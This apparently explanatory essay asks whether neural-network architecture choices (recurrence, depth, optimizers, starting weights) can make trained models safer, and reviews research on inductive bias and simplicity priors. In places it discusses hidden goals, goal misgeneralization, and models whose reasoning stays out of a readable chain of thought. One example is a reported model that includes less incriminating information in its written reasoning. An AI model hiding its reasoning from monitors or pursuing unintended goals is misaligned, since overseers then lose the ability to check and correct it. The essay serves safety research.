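# Architecture choice as a way to make trained AI models safer

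## What an architecture fixes and what training decides

A neural network's architecture is the layout of its computation: how many layers it has, which parts feed which, and whether any part runs more than once. Engineers choose the layout before training starts, and training doesn't change it. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers (billions in a large language model) that determine what the layout computes. Using architecture as a safety measure means choosing a layout for what training will probably produce in it. For instance, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that developers may want to avoid layouts with internal loops, so that people can still follow a language model's reasoning by reading what it writes.

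Proposals to make models safer through the choice of architecture assume that an architecture makes some solutions easier for training to reach than others. This is true, but the size of the effect is harder to determine because the data, the training algorithm and the random initial weights also affect the result.

### Many functions fit the same data

A network performs a long series of arithmetic steps on its input, which is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, puts every sum through a simple non-linear step (one common choice replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer.

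Training begins with random weights. An algorithm called the optimizer compares the network's answers with those in the training data, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The classic optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each adjustment from a small random sample of examples. Adam is a widely used variant. Once training stops, the network is a function, a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs.

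The training data rarely determine which function that will be. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, study a case small enough that the possible functions can be counted. Their network reads seven binary digits and answers 0 or 1, so there are 128 possible inputs. If it is trained on the right answers for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit every training example and differ only on the other 64 inputs. A learner that picked among these functions at random would do no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Trained networks do much better than chance when the target rule is simple, so something other than the data must be determining which of these functions they learn.

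Inductive bias is everything apart from the training data that makes one solution more likely than another that fits the data equally well. Every learning algorithm needs it. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) traces this point to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that any learning algorithm generalizes better on some kinds of problem and worse on others. Many solutions can fit the data equally well in real problems as well as toy ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline "underspecified" if it could return many different models with similar accuracy on the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other kinds of data.

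One part of inductive bias exists before any training, and it has an exact definition. Take an architecture, draw its weights at random, and see which function comes out. The prior over functions is the probability of each function under such draws:

P(f) = ∫ 𝟙{N(θ) = f} p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the full set of weights, p(θ) is the distribution they are drawn from, and N(θ) is the function the network computes with them. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when that function is f and 0 otherwise. The integral can be approximated by sampling. Mingard and colleagues drew weights 100 million times for a ten-layer network on the seven-digit problem and counted how often each function appeared. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and almost certainly none would turn up twice. Instead, the probability was heavily concentrated on functions with short descriptions,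 a tendency called simplicity bias. Because the formula includes p(θ), the prior depends on how the starting weights are drawn as well as on the architecture.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all frontier AI systems use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer has an attention part, which lets each position in the text draw in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model used as an example in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* by the machine-learning writer Raschka, has 22 layers. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers at the last position into a probability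 for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. This whole process is called a forward pass and produces one token. The program adds that token to the text and starts the next pass.

Information in a transformer moves only up, from layer to layer, and right, when attention carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. Layer 5 at the current token can therefore use what layer 4 computed at all the previous tokens, but not what layer 20 computed there. Layer 20's results can reach layer 5 only by influencing which token the network writes, because that token is fed back in at the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading models' reasoning on this fact. The written token also carries little information compared with what the layers compute. In one model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built for their calculations,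 each layer works with 2,048 numbers per token, while the written token is one choice from a vocabulary of 151,936, or about 17 bits.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Raschka's example, a model looks for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. It writes down 5 and 5, notes that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Each written step is fed back into the network's first layer, so the reasoning can run to many more consecutive steps than the network has layers, which would be impossible without the text. If a task needs enough consecutive steps, some of the reasoning therefore has to be written out. Korbak and colleagues caution that other relevant reasoning may stay out of the text, and that the architecture does not guarantee that people will understand the part that does appear.

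Three departures from the plain stack of layers matter for safety: recurrence, modules and bottlenecks. Recurrence sends a layer's output back into the same layer or an earlier one, which lets the network compute for longer before it writes anything. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers twice for each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model also uses such loops, which the company's chief scientist did not deny. A module is a part of the network with its own weights and limited connections to the rest. A bottleneck is a point, such as the written token, that all the information between two parts has to pass through.

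### Alike in training, different afterwards

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set out to produce networks that agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket close before it has opened. The string (()) satisfies both rules, and (())) satisfies neither. The string )( satisfies only the counting rule, and the researchers excluded all such strings from the training set.

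All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their training scores could not have shown how they would differ on a thousand strings for which the rules give different answers. One cluster accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule would, and another rejected most of them. A few networks followed neither rule and went by the first bracket alone, though only on the unfamiliar strings.

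No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, but networks with two or three layers could learn either rule. Which one they learned depended partly on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, and partly on the random seed.

Safety researchers worry about two structures, learned search and hidden goals. Learned search is a process inside a trained network that generates possible actions or plans, evaluates them and selects among them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) stresses that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in without searching for anything.

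A hidden goal is an objective that a trained network represents and acts on but that its developers did not intend and cannot see in its ordinary outputs. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how one might arise with a maze in which every door happens to be red during training. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same reward then, but they would go to different places if the doors were blue and the maze contained other red objects.

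A real experiment produced a result similar to the maze example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform video game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. The agent may have had a goal of reaching the end, or only a habit of moving right, with no goal represented anywhere, and we can't tell which by watching it play.

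### What a designer has to settle

Anyone who picks an architecture for safety needs to ask whether the architecture determines enough of the outcome to matter, and whether any constraint acts on the dangerous structures without removing the useful ones.

CoinRun gives reason for caution on the first question. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and fixed the fault by changing the training data. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. The bracket networks are more encouraging about the architecture's influence, since depth made such a difference, but they raise a problem for the second question. A bracket checker needs the nesting rule, and cutting the network to one layer removed that rule while leaving the counting shortcut in place. With search, useful and harmful abilities may well overlap more, because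 a network that can plan a delivery route already has much of what it would need to plan something harmful.

An architectural constraint can *prevent* a structure, *disfavour* it or *expose* it. Evidence that it does one of these is often not evidence that it does another.

An architecture prevents a structure if no setting of its weights can produce that structure. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such hard constraints restriction biases and gives the convolutional network as the standard example. A designer makes one by removing many connections from a fully connected network and forcing others to share weights, so that the network treats a pattern in an image the same way wherever it appears. In theory this symmetry holds for any data, but in practice it is broken by aliasing, a distortion that comes from sampling an image too coarsely. Wilson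 cites measurements in which trained vision transformers, which have no such constraint, were even more consistent under shifts than convolutional networks. A claim that an architecture prevents a structure therefore needs a test on the working network as well as an argument from its design. Failing to find the structure in trained networks is not enough to show prevention either. None of the ninety one-layer bracket networks learned nesting, but this does not prove that one layer cannot represent the rule.

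Disfavouring leaves the structure possible and makes it less likely. Wilson's term is a soft inductive bias, and the simplest illustration is a curve-fitting formula with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. Given points on a straight line, it settles on a straight line. Given points that need a wiggly curve, it uses the higher terms after all. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

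Every function that fits the training set S perfectly has the same likelihood P(S | f), so the odds between two such functions stay the same as under the prior. A function that gets the training examples wrong is ruled out, however high its prior probability. Insofar as training resembles this calculation, a disfavoured structure stays rare only while some alternative fits equally well. If the task rewards search and no alternative fits, a bias against search won't prevent the model from learning it.

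Wilson recommends soft biases over hard ones because real data rarely satisfy a constraint exactly and a flexible model can adapt. This is good advice for accuracy but applies poorly to safety, where a designer may want a structure to be absent even when it would help the model fit the training data.

Exposing a structure means letting it form but arranging the layout so that people can see it. The chain of thought is the main example. According to Korbak and colleagues, a model might reason in writing because it needs to, when a task takes more consecutive steps than a forward pass allows, or because it tends to. Only the need comes from the architecture, while the tendency comes from training and can fade from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in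 its chain of thought.

The bracket networks show another way that visible traces can mislead. Li and colleagues looked at attention on ordinary strings and found that some networks had parts that tracked whether a bracket had closed too early. These networks usually went on to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, so the trace predicted the behaviour well. But when the researchers disabled these parts one type at a time, some turned out to have been suppressing the nesting rule rather than carrying it out. An engineer who removed these parts to eliminate the behaviour could have strengthened it.

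## Measuring the architecture's share of the prior over functions

To find out how much of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, researchers first build a collection of networks without an optimizer. They draw the weights at random, keep the network only if it gets every training example right, and repeat until they have enough networks. Then they train a second collection with SGD, using the same architecture and examples, and compare the two collections on new inputs.

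This procedure is called guess and check. If the randomly drawn networks beat chance on the new inputs, the bias must come from the architecture together with the distribution of the weights, because no gradient descent was used. The difference in performance between the trained and random networks measures what SGD has added.

Guess and check is also a way of applying Bayes' rule. Each draw samples from the prior P(f), which is f's share of weight space, and discarding the networks that fail on the training set S leaves

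P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every f that fits S

and zero for all other functions. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over the functions that fit, which is also the chance that a single draw fits. Trained networks have a distribution of their own, P_SGD(f | S), the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random weights. The experiment compares these two distributions. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, spell out the "volume hypothesis" behind it: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of the space than those that don't.

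The drawback of direct guess and check is the number of attempts it takes. Someone who guessed 32 yes-or-no labels by flipping coins would get them all right about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each further label would double the number of attempts needed. Researchers have therefore used the method only on two-class problems with a few dozen training examples at most. For anything larger, they approximate P(f | S).

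### How steep the prior is

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured the prior on the seven-digit problem, where a function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units and used ReLU, a non-linear step that replaces negative values with zero. They drew its weights up to 10¹⁰ times and ranked the functions by how often each came up.

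The frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the function at rank r has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸). The most common function therefore accounts for about 1.1% of draws, and the second most common for about half that. The formula has no adjustable parameters. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, it implies probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample could confirm only about the top ten of those orders. Different Gaussian and uniform weight distributions gave almost the same curve.

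The common functions were simple ones. In theory the complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's answers (its Kolmogorov complexity). Nobody can compute that in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote the 128 answers as a string and measured how far a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a standard method of file compression, could shrink it. They compared the results with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

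P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map from weights to functions but not on f. The bound holds because anyone who has the map can list its outputs in order of probability and give the most likely ones the shortest labels. If the map itself is easy to describe, a function that comes up often must then have a short description. The bound only sets a ceiling, so simple functions can still be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the bound shows what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a given map is biased. The evidence that networks are biased comes from the sampling.

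Suppose two functions fit the training data equally well, one with a complexity of 20 bits and the other with 40, and suppose both lie exactly on the bound. The constant b cancels, and the odds between them are

P(f₂₀) / P(f₄₀) = 2^(a(40 − 20)) = 2^(20a)

With a = 1, the prior favours the simpler function by 2²⁰, or about a million to one, and with a = 0.5 by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. An optimizer can reverse these odds only if it has its own bias toward the complex function. Let w(f) = P_SGD(f | S) / P(f | S) be the factor by which SGD reaches f more often than guess and check does. To reverse the odds, w must be over a million times larger for the complex function than for the simple one when a = 1, and over a thousand times larger when a = 0.5. A single training example that the simple function gets wrong would reverse them much more easily.

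These odds compare two individual functions, and the odds between classes of functions can be quite different. In their Occam's razor paper, Mingard and colleagues stress that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ, so there are about a million times as many 40-bit functions as 20-bit ones. When a = 1, this growth cancels the penalty on complexity, and every complexity level gets roughly the same total probability. When a = 0.5, the 40-bit functions together outweigh the 20-bit ones by a thousand to one, even though each is a thousand times less likely. A safety claim usually concerns a class, such as all the functions that follow some unintended rule, so the size of the class matters as much as the complexity of its simplest member.

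Mingard and colleagues varied σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights, from 1 to 8 in their ten-layer network to test the effect of a weaker prior. The network used tanh, an S-shaped non-linear function. Large values of σ_w put such a network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives *a* = 1 in the ordered regime and *a* < 1 in the chaotic one.

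Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from a thousand different starts. The σ_w = 1 network typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically learned more complex ones and made many more mistakes on simple targets, so SGD did not make up for the weaker prior.

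This experiment varied only the scale of the weights, σ_w, and kept the layout fixed, though it is often cited as evidence of the power of architecture. Because SGD started from those weights, changing their scale affected its starting point as well as the prior. With ReLU in place of tanh, the prior barely changed as σ_w grew, so the case for crediting the layout is stronger for ReLU networks.

A designer can't simply make the prior as steep as possible. According to Mingard, a prior that falls off faster than Zipf's law fails to fit many target functions, and one that falls off more slowly guarantees some error on new inputs.

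### Whether SGD follows the prior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison on ordinary machine-learning data. In the main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images. The network could fit the training set and still produce any of the about 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers.

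They trained the network with SGD a million times. Guess and check would never have finished with 10,000 labels, so they compared the SGD results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a randomly weighted network with infinitely wide layers. They drew a million samples from it, conditioned on the training labels.

The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods also tended to produce the same functions. The 913 functions they shared accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. In the worked example above, a factor of ten would still leave the simpler function far more probable, whether a was 1 or 0.5.

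Similar correlations appeared with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, and with Adam and three other optimizers. One of the convolutional experiments added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image. This raised the probability of the most accurate function found, both in the estimated posterior and among networks trained with Adam. The change in architecture altered the prior, and the trained networks changed in the same direction.

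The agreement weakened when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The error rose to 5.80% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for SGD. The functions that both methods found still held 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's. The researchers explain that the corrupted data left a much flatter posterior, so smaller influences on SGD could decide the outcome. For a designer, then, the prior is a good guide when it strongly favours a few functions. If a safe function and an unsafe one have similar prior probability, details of training may well determine which one the model learns.

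There are two reasons to be cautious about the close match. First, the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that results obtained this way don't apply to practical ones. Second, the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks that counted as the same function in the MNIST experiment could still disagree on unfamiliar images, as the bracket classifiers in the previous section did on unfamiliar strings despite agreeing almost perfectly on familiar ones.

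### Guess and check with real networks

Experiments on networks of finite width also support the idea that the optimizer might not matter much. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier VGG13 with eleven gradient-based methods and two that used no gradients. All thirteen versions generalized far better than a linear model, although some generalized better than others.

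In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) went further and trained networks with several gradient-free methods, including guess and check. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's when training data were scarce and concluded that generalization doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

Peleg and Hein reran the guess-and-check comparison and traced the two methods' similar accuracy to poorly chosen starting weights for SGD. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly. When they drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%,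 while guess and check's accuracy barely changed.

The reason is the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number rescales the outputs but doesn't change which class scores highest, so scale doesn't affect guess and check, though it greatly affects SGD. Large weights produce confident outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the last training image is classified correctly. SGD's updates then shrink to almost nothing, and training stalls with a decision boundary very close to the training examples.

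Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved nearly all of them on new images. Good solutions must therefore be fairly rare among the weight settings that fit the training data, and SGD moves towards them.

This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST result of Mingard and colleagues, where the Gaussian process did slightly better than SGD. The experiments differ in the number of examples (16 against 10,000) and the width of the networks (finite against infinite). The amount of data probably explains part of the difference, because Mingard and colleagues found that the two distributions agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Nobody can test this directly because guess and check is infeasible on training sets that large.

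Peleg and Hein then varied the size of a LeNet, a small ResNet and a plain fully connected network. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD. Width barely improved the results of guess and check and did not change its chance of fitting the training images, so Peleg and Hein credit the benefit of width to SGD. Extra layers made the results of guess and check consistently worse and those of SGD either worse or no better, so they attribute the harm of depth to the architecture. They limit this claim to small training sets, since deep networks are known to generalize well with enough data.

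### Which parts make a network simple

If the layout produces a simplicity bias, some components should matter more than others. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for these components in untrained networks. They gave a network random weights, fed it a regular grid of inputs and recorded the outputs. With two input numbers, the outputs form a grey-scale picture of the function. They scored each picture by how much rapid variation it contained (its Fourier frequencies), by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compressed. The three scores agreed closely.

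ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian functions as the non-linear step, complexity rose sharply as the networks got deeper or their weights larger. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity to some of the lowest levels for every type of non-linear step. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size, also lowered complexity and removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity, while width had no effect.

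Simplicity bias is thus a property of particular designs. Teney and colleagues built a network that, with random weights, produces functions containing all frequencies equally, which look like white noise when plotted as images. SGD can train this network to fit data, but it generalizes so badly that they call it practically useless. They also report that guess and check no longer finds good solutions when this network replaces the one Chiang and colleagues used, but still does when only the loss function is changed.

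The bias carried over to trained networks. In one task, the network had to add up a list of whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by M was small. The smaller M is, the more often the right answer flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the version with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, they could still fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Tuning a multiplier that shifts the complexity a network is biased toward let some networks with other activation functions solve all three versions. Others failed at every setting, so a bias toward the right level of complexity was not enough by itself.

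A second task bears more directly on safety. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band next to each handwritten digit and made both the colour and the digit predict the correct answer in training. They then tested the networks on images where only one of the two was informative. Networks with a strong bias towards simplicity relied on the colour. Networks with a moderate bias towards complexity did best on the digit, and those with a stronger one did worse. The simplest rule that fits the training data may not be the one the designer wanted, and in this task a stronger simplicity bias made networks more likely to learn the unwanted rule.

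### Three answers about width and depth

Neural network designers choose width and depth before almost anything else, so it would be useful to know how each affects the prior. Alexander and colleagues addressed this question with proofs about matrix factorization, in which a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The true table has low rank, meaning that a few rows are enough to generate all the others. The learner represents its guess as a product of several matrices, which correspond to a network's layers.

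Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, both for purely linear layers and for a class of non-linear steps that includes tanh. In the limit, it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalizes well in cases of this kind. They describe their result as the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent. They also proved that depth has the opposite effect when the layers are linear and the weights are Gaussian and suitably normalized. Guess and check then improves as the number of matrices grows, until it generalizes perfectly.

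Both results have a rough intuitive explanation. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so matching the measurements gives no information about the rest of the table. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, meaning that every row is nearly a multiple of a single row, so deep products are biased towards the kind of table the learner is meant to recover.

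| Study | System | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Small image classifiers, few training images | Helps SGD; guess and check unchanged | Hurts guess and check; SGD worse or level |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Guess and check falls to chance; gradient descent stays good | Guess and check becomes perfect; gradient descent stays good |
| Teney and colleagues | Untrained networks | No effect on complexity | More complex functions, but not with ReLU or residual connections |

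All three studies agree that a wider network doesn't have a more helpful prior, but they conflict on depth. Alexander and colleagues suspect that confounding factors affected Peleg and Hein's result, but their theorem on depth covers only linear layers, and real networks aren't linear. Teney and colleagues' results suggest that the other components matter too, since extra tanh layers make random functions much more complex and extra ReLU layers don't. This evidence doesn't support a general claim that shallow networks have a stronger or weaker bias towards simplicity. Such a claim would have to specify the non-linear step, the connections between layers and the scale of the weights.

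### Transformers and larger models

The evidence on transformers is much more limited. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, random weights, prompted it with one random token and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the most likely next token. They repeated this a thousand times with new random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible, although an untrained model could in principle have produced patternless ones. Replacing the model's usual non-linear step with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them simpler, much as in the small networks. Teney and colleagues conclude that a transformer's bias comes from its components. Attention biases it towards complexity, while residual connections and layer normalization bias it towards simplicity.

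This experiment measures a transformer's prior only through one coarse property of its output. It omits the key step of guess and check, which is to keep the random networks that fit some data and compare them with trained ones. None of the studies in this section does that for a transformer language model. Their comparisons cover fully connected, convolutional and small recurrent networks, nearly always on questions with two possible answers.

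The prior may also matter less in large models. Mingard's thesis argues that SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks and examines how this approximation fails when feature learning begins. Feature learning means that training changes what the network's internal units respond to. In the infinitely wide networks of the Gaussian process, the units keep their random initial responses, and training changes only how they are combined. In the Occam's razor paper, Mingard and colleagues write that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces. They claim to explain only why networks generalize at all, not what makes one good network better than another, which is the relevant question when choosing between two modern architectures for safety.

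### What "simple" means for a network

Safety arguments also often appeal to simplicity, for example in discussing whether training is more likely to produce a network with a simple hidden goal or one with a complicated intended goal. The measurements in this section don't directly apply to such arguments, because they measure the complexity of a function's outputs.

The parity function is easy to describe in English but hard for standard networks to learn. It outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd, so changing any single digit flips the answer. Teney and colleagues note that such rapidly varying functions are hard for standard architectures to learn. Mingard's thesis offers a measure of simplicity that fits this behaviour better than the length of an English sentence. It studies a simplified network that corresponds exactly to Boolean formulas of a certain form, lists of conditions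 joined by "or", and finds that the prior exponentially favours functions with short lists. Parity on seven digits needs 64 conditions, one for each input with an odd number of ones.

Nobody has a comparable measure for goals. The LessWrong forum post *qapr 4 inductive biases*, a review of inductive-bias research, makes this point using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical tool that indicates how easily a new network can learn each of a range of functions. Those functions are easy to rank by frequency but not by how much they would incline a network towards a goal such as liking geese. The review suggests that this is why so much of the literature discusses frequency.

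The prior over functions also doesn't capture *how* a network arrives at its answers. One setting of the weights might find the best move in a game by searching through possible plans, while another might use a large store of memorized responses. If they give the same answer to every input, they compute the same function f, and P(f) is the sum of their shares of weight space. An architecture could make the searching version much rarer and the memorizing version more common without changing P(f). To detect such an effect, researchers would have to sort the networks that compute each function by their internal workings, which requires a reliable test for search inside a network.

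## Checking what the optimizer, starting weights and data can override

Randomly drawn weights show which functions an architecture tends to produce before training. Training adds an optimizer, a particular set of starting weights and a large body of data, any of which might reverse that tendency. Researchers can test this by keeping the architecture fixed and changing one of the other factors.

### Different optimizers, different solutions

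The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but training reaches only some of them. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the optimizer helps determine which ones. It gives the example of recurrent networks, which theorists have known since the 1990s can in principle carry out any computation. Training may still fail to reach some functions because the gradient fades to nothing along the way, leaving the optimizer no signal to follow. If a structure never appears in training, the optimizer may therefore be the cause, and a better one could produce the structure in the same architecture.

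In one experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of the MNIST digits in sequence, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, which takes into account how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three optimizers started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions.

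Some biases can be built into either the network or the optimizer. For example, one method produces networks with many near-zero weights by rewriting each weight as a power of another number, which makes small weights change slowly. Pascanu and colleagues argue that engineers can get the same behaviour without changing the network by multiplying the update to each weight θ by |θ|^β, with β above 0. This helps anyone who starts from a pretrained model and can no longer change its architecture.

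Developers usually choose an optimizer for speed. Muon, a newer one, trains multi-billion-parameter models at roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency, according to results cited in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Its update differs from SGD's in one step. Let G be the gradient for a weight matrix W, averaged over recent steps, and factor it as G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strength of each independent direction in G. Muon then applies

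W ← W − ηUVᵀ

where η is the step size. Because the update omits S, weak and strong directions get steps of the same size.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that the choice of optimizer can change which features a network relies on. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later, so the learned function grows more complex in stages. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at once. The researchers also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits to which they had added a single bright pixel, whose position also indicated the label. When they tested the classifiers on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the SGD network relied more on the digit and the Muon network more on the pixel. With a brighter pixel in training, the Muon network was better than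 the SGD network at recognizing digits without the pixel. Neither optimizer is safer against shortcuts in general, because the result depends on which feature is stronger in the data.

In the same paper, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it did badly at it. Dragutinović and colleagues caution that they did not test large models, and that nobody yet knows how to train large models with SGD.

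Evidence from larger models is more reassuring about the optimizer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained GPT-style language models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimizers, including Adam and Muon. They asked whether two trained models, θ and θ′, differ in loss by the same amount on every piece of held-out text d:

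L(θ, d) − L(θ′, d) = C

If C is constant, one model predicts better than the other, but the same text is easy or hard for both. C was nearly constant for every optimizer after about 2,000 training steps. For example, Adam's loss was about 0.07 higher than Muon's on easy and hard text alike.

The pattern also held under moderate changes to the architecture, such as different position encodings, attention limited to a sliding window and different non-linear steps. It did not hold when the researchers compared a network 768 units wide with one 64 units wide.

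This result does not rule out differences that matter to safety. The researchers compared losses averaged over batches of text, which could hide a rare behaviour, and the constant gap did not appear on strings of random tokens. The internal states of models trained with different optimizers also grew less alike during training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Adam and Muon produce structurally different weights, and that fine-tuning works less well when it uses a different optimizer from pretraining.

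### Learned starting weights

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difference between architectures remained when they changed the starting weights. They found the new weights by meta-learning, an outer round of training that searches for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn new tasks of a given kind.

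Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models from four families: multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks), convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process their input piece by piece. They used three kinds of task that called for different biases, including arithmetic with remainders and recognizing handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. They also varied how they presented the data.

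Starting weights learned through meta-learning greatly reduced the performance differences between architectures and between ways of presenting the data, and in some cases eliminated them. Some gaps between architectures remained, such as LSTMs lagging on Omniglot. In those cases, the architectures that did well from random weights tended to benefit more from meta-learning too. Every architecture did poorly on problems far from its meta-training, such as finding remainders after division by numbers well outside the range it was trained on.

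Bencomo and colleagues looked for starting weights that would help, so their result shows how far starting weights can compensate for an architecture, but not how far they usually do. They also compared the networks' performance, not the functions the networks had learned. Even so, the result undermines the argument that an architecture is safer because it rarely learns to search when training starts from random weights. Other starting weights might make search easy to learn in the same architecture.

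### Pretraining as a starting point

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. The later stages start from the pretrained weights rather than random ones. A bias that researchers measured with random weights therefore describes the start of pretraining, and may not predict well what reinforcement learning will produce.

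Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much the pretrained starting point affects generalization after fine-tuning. They pretrained a six-layer transformer 278 times on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions combined cities from both groups.

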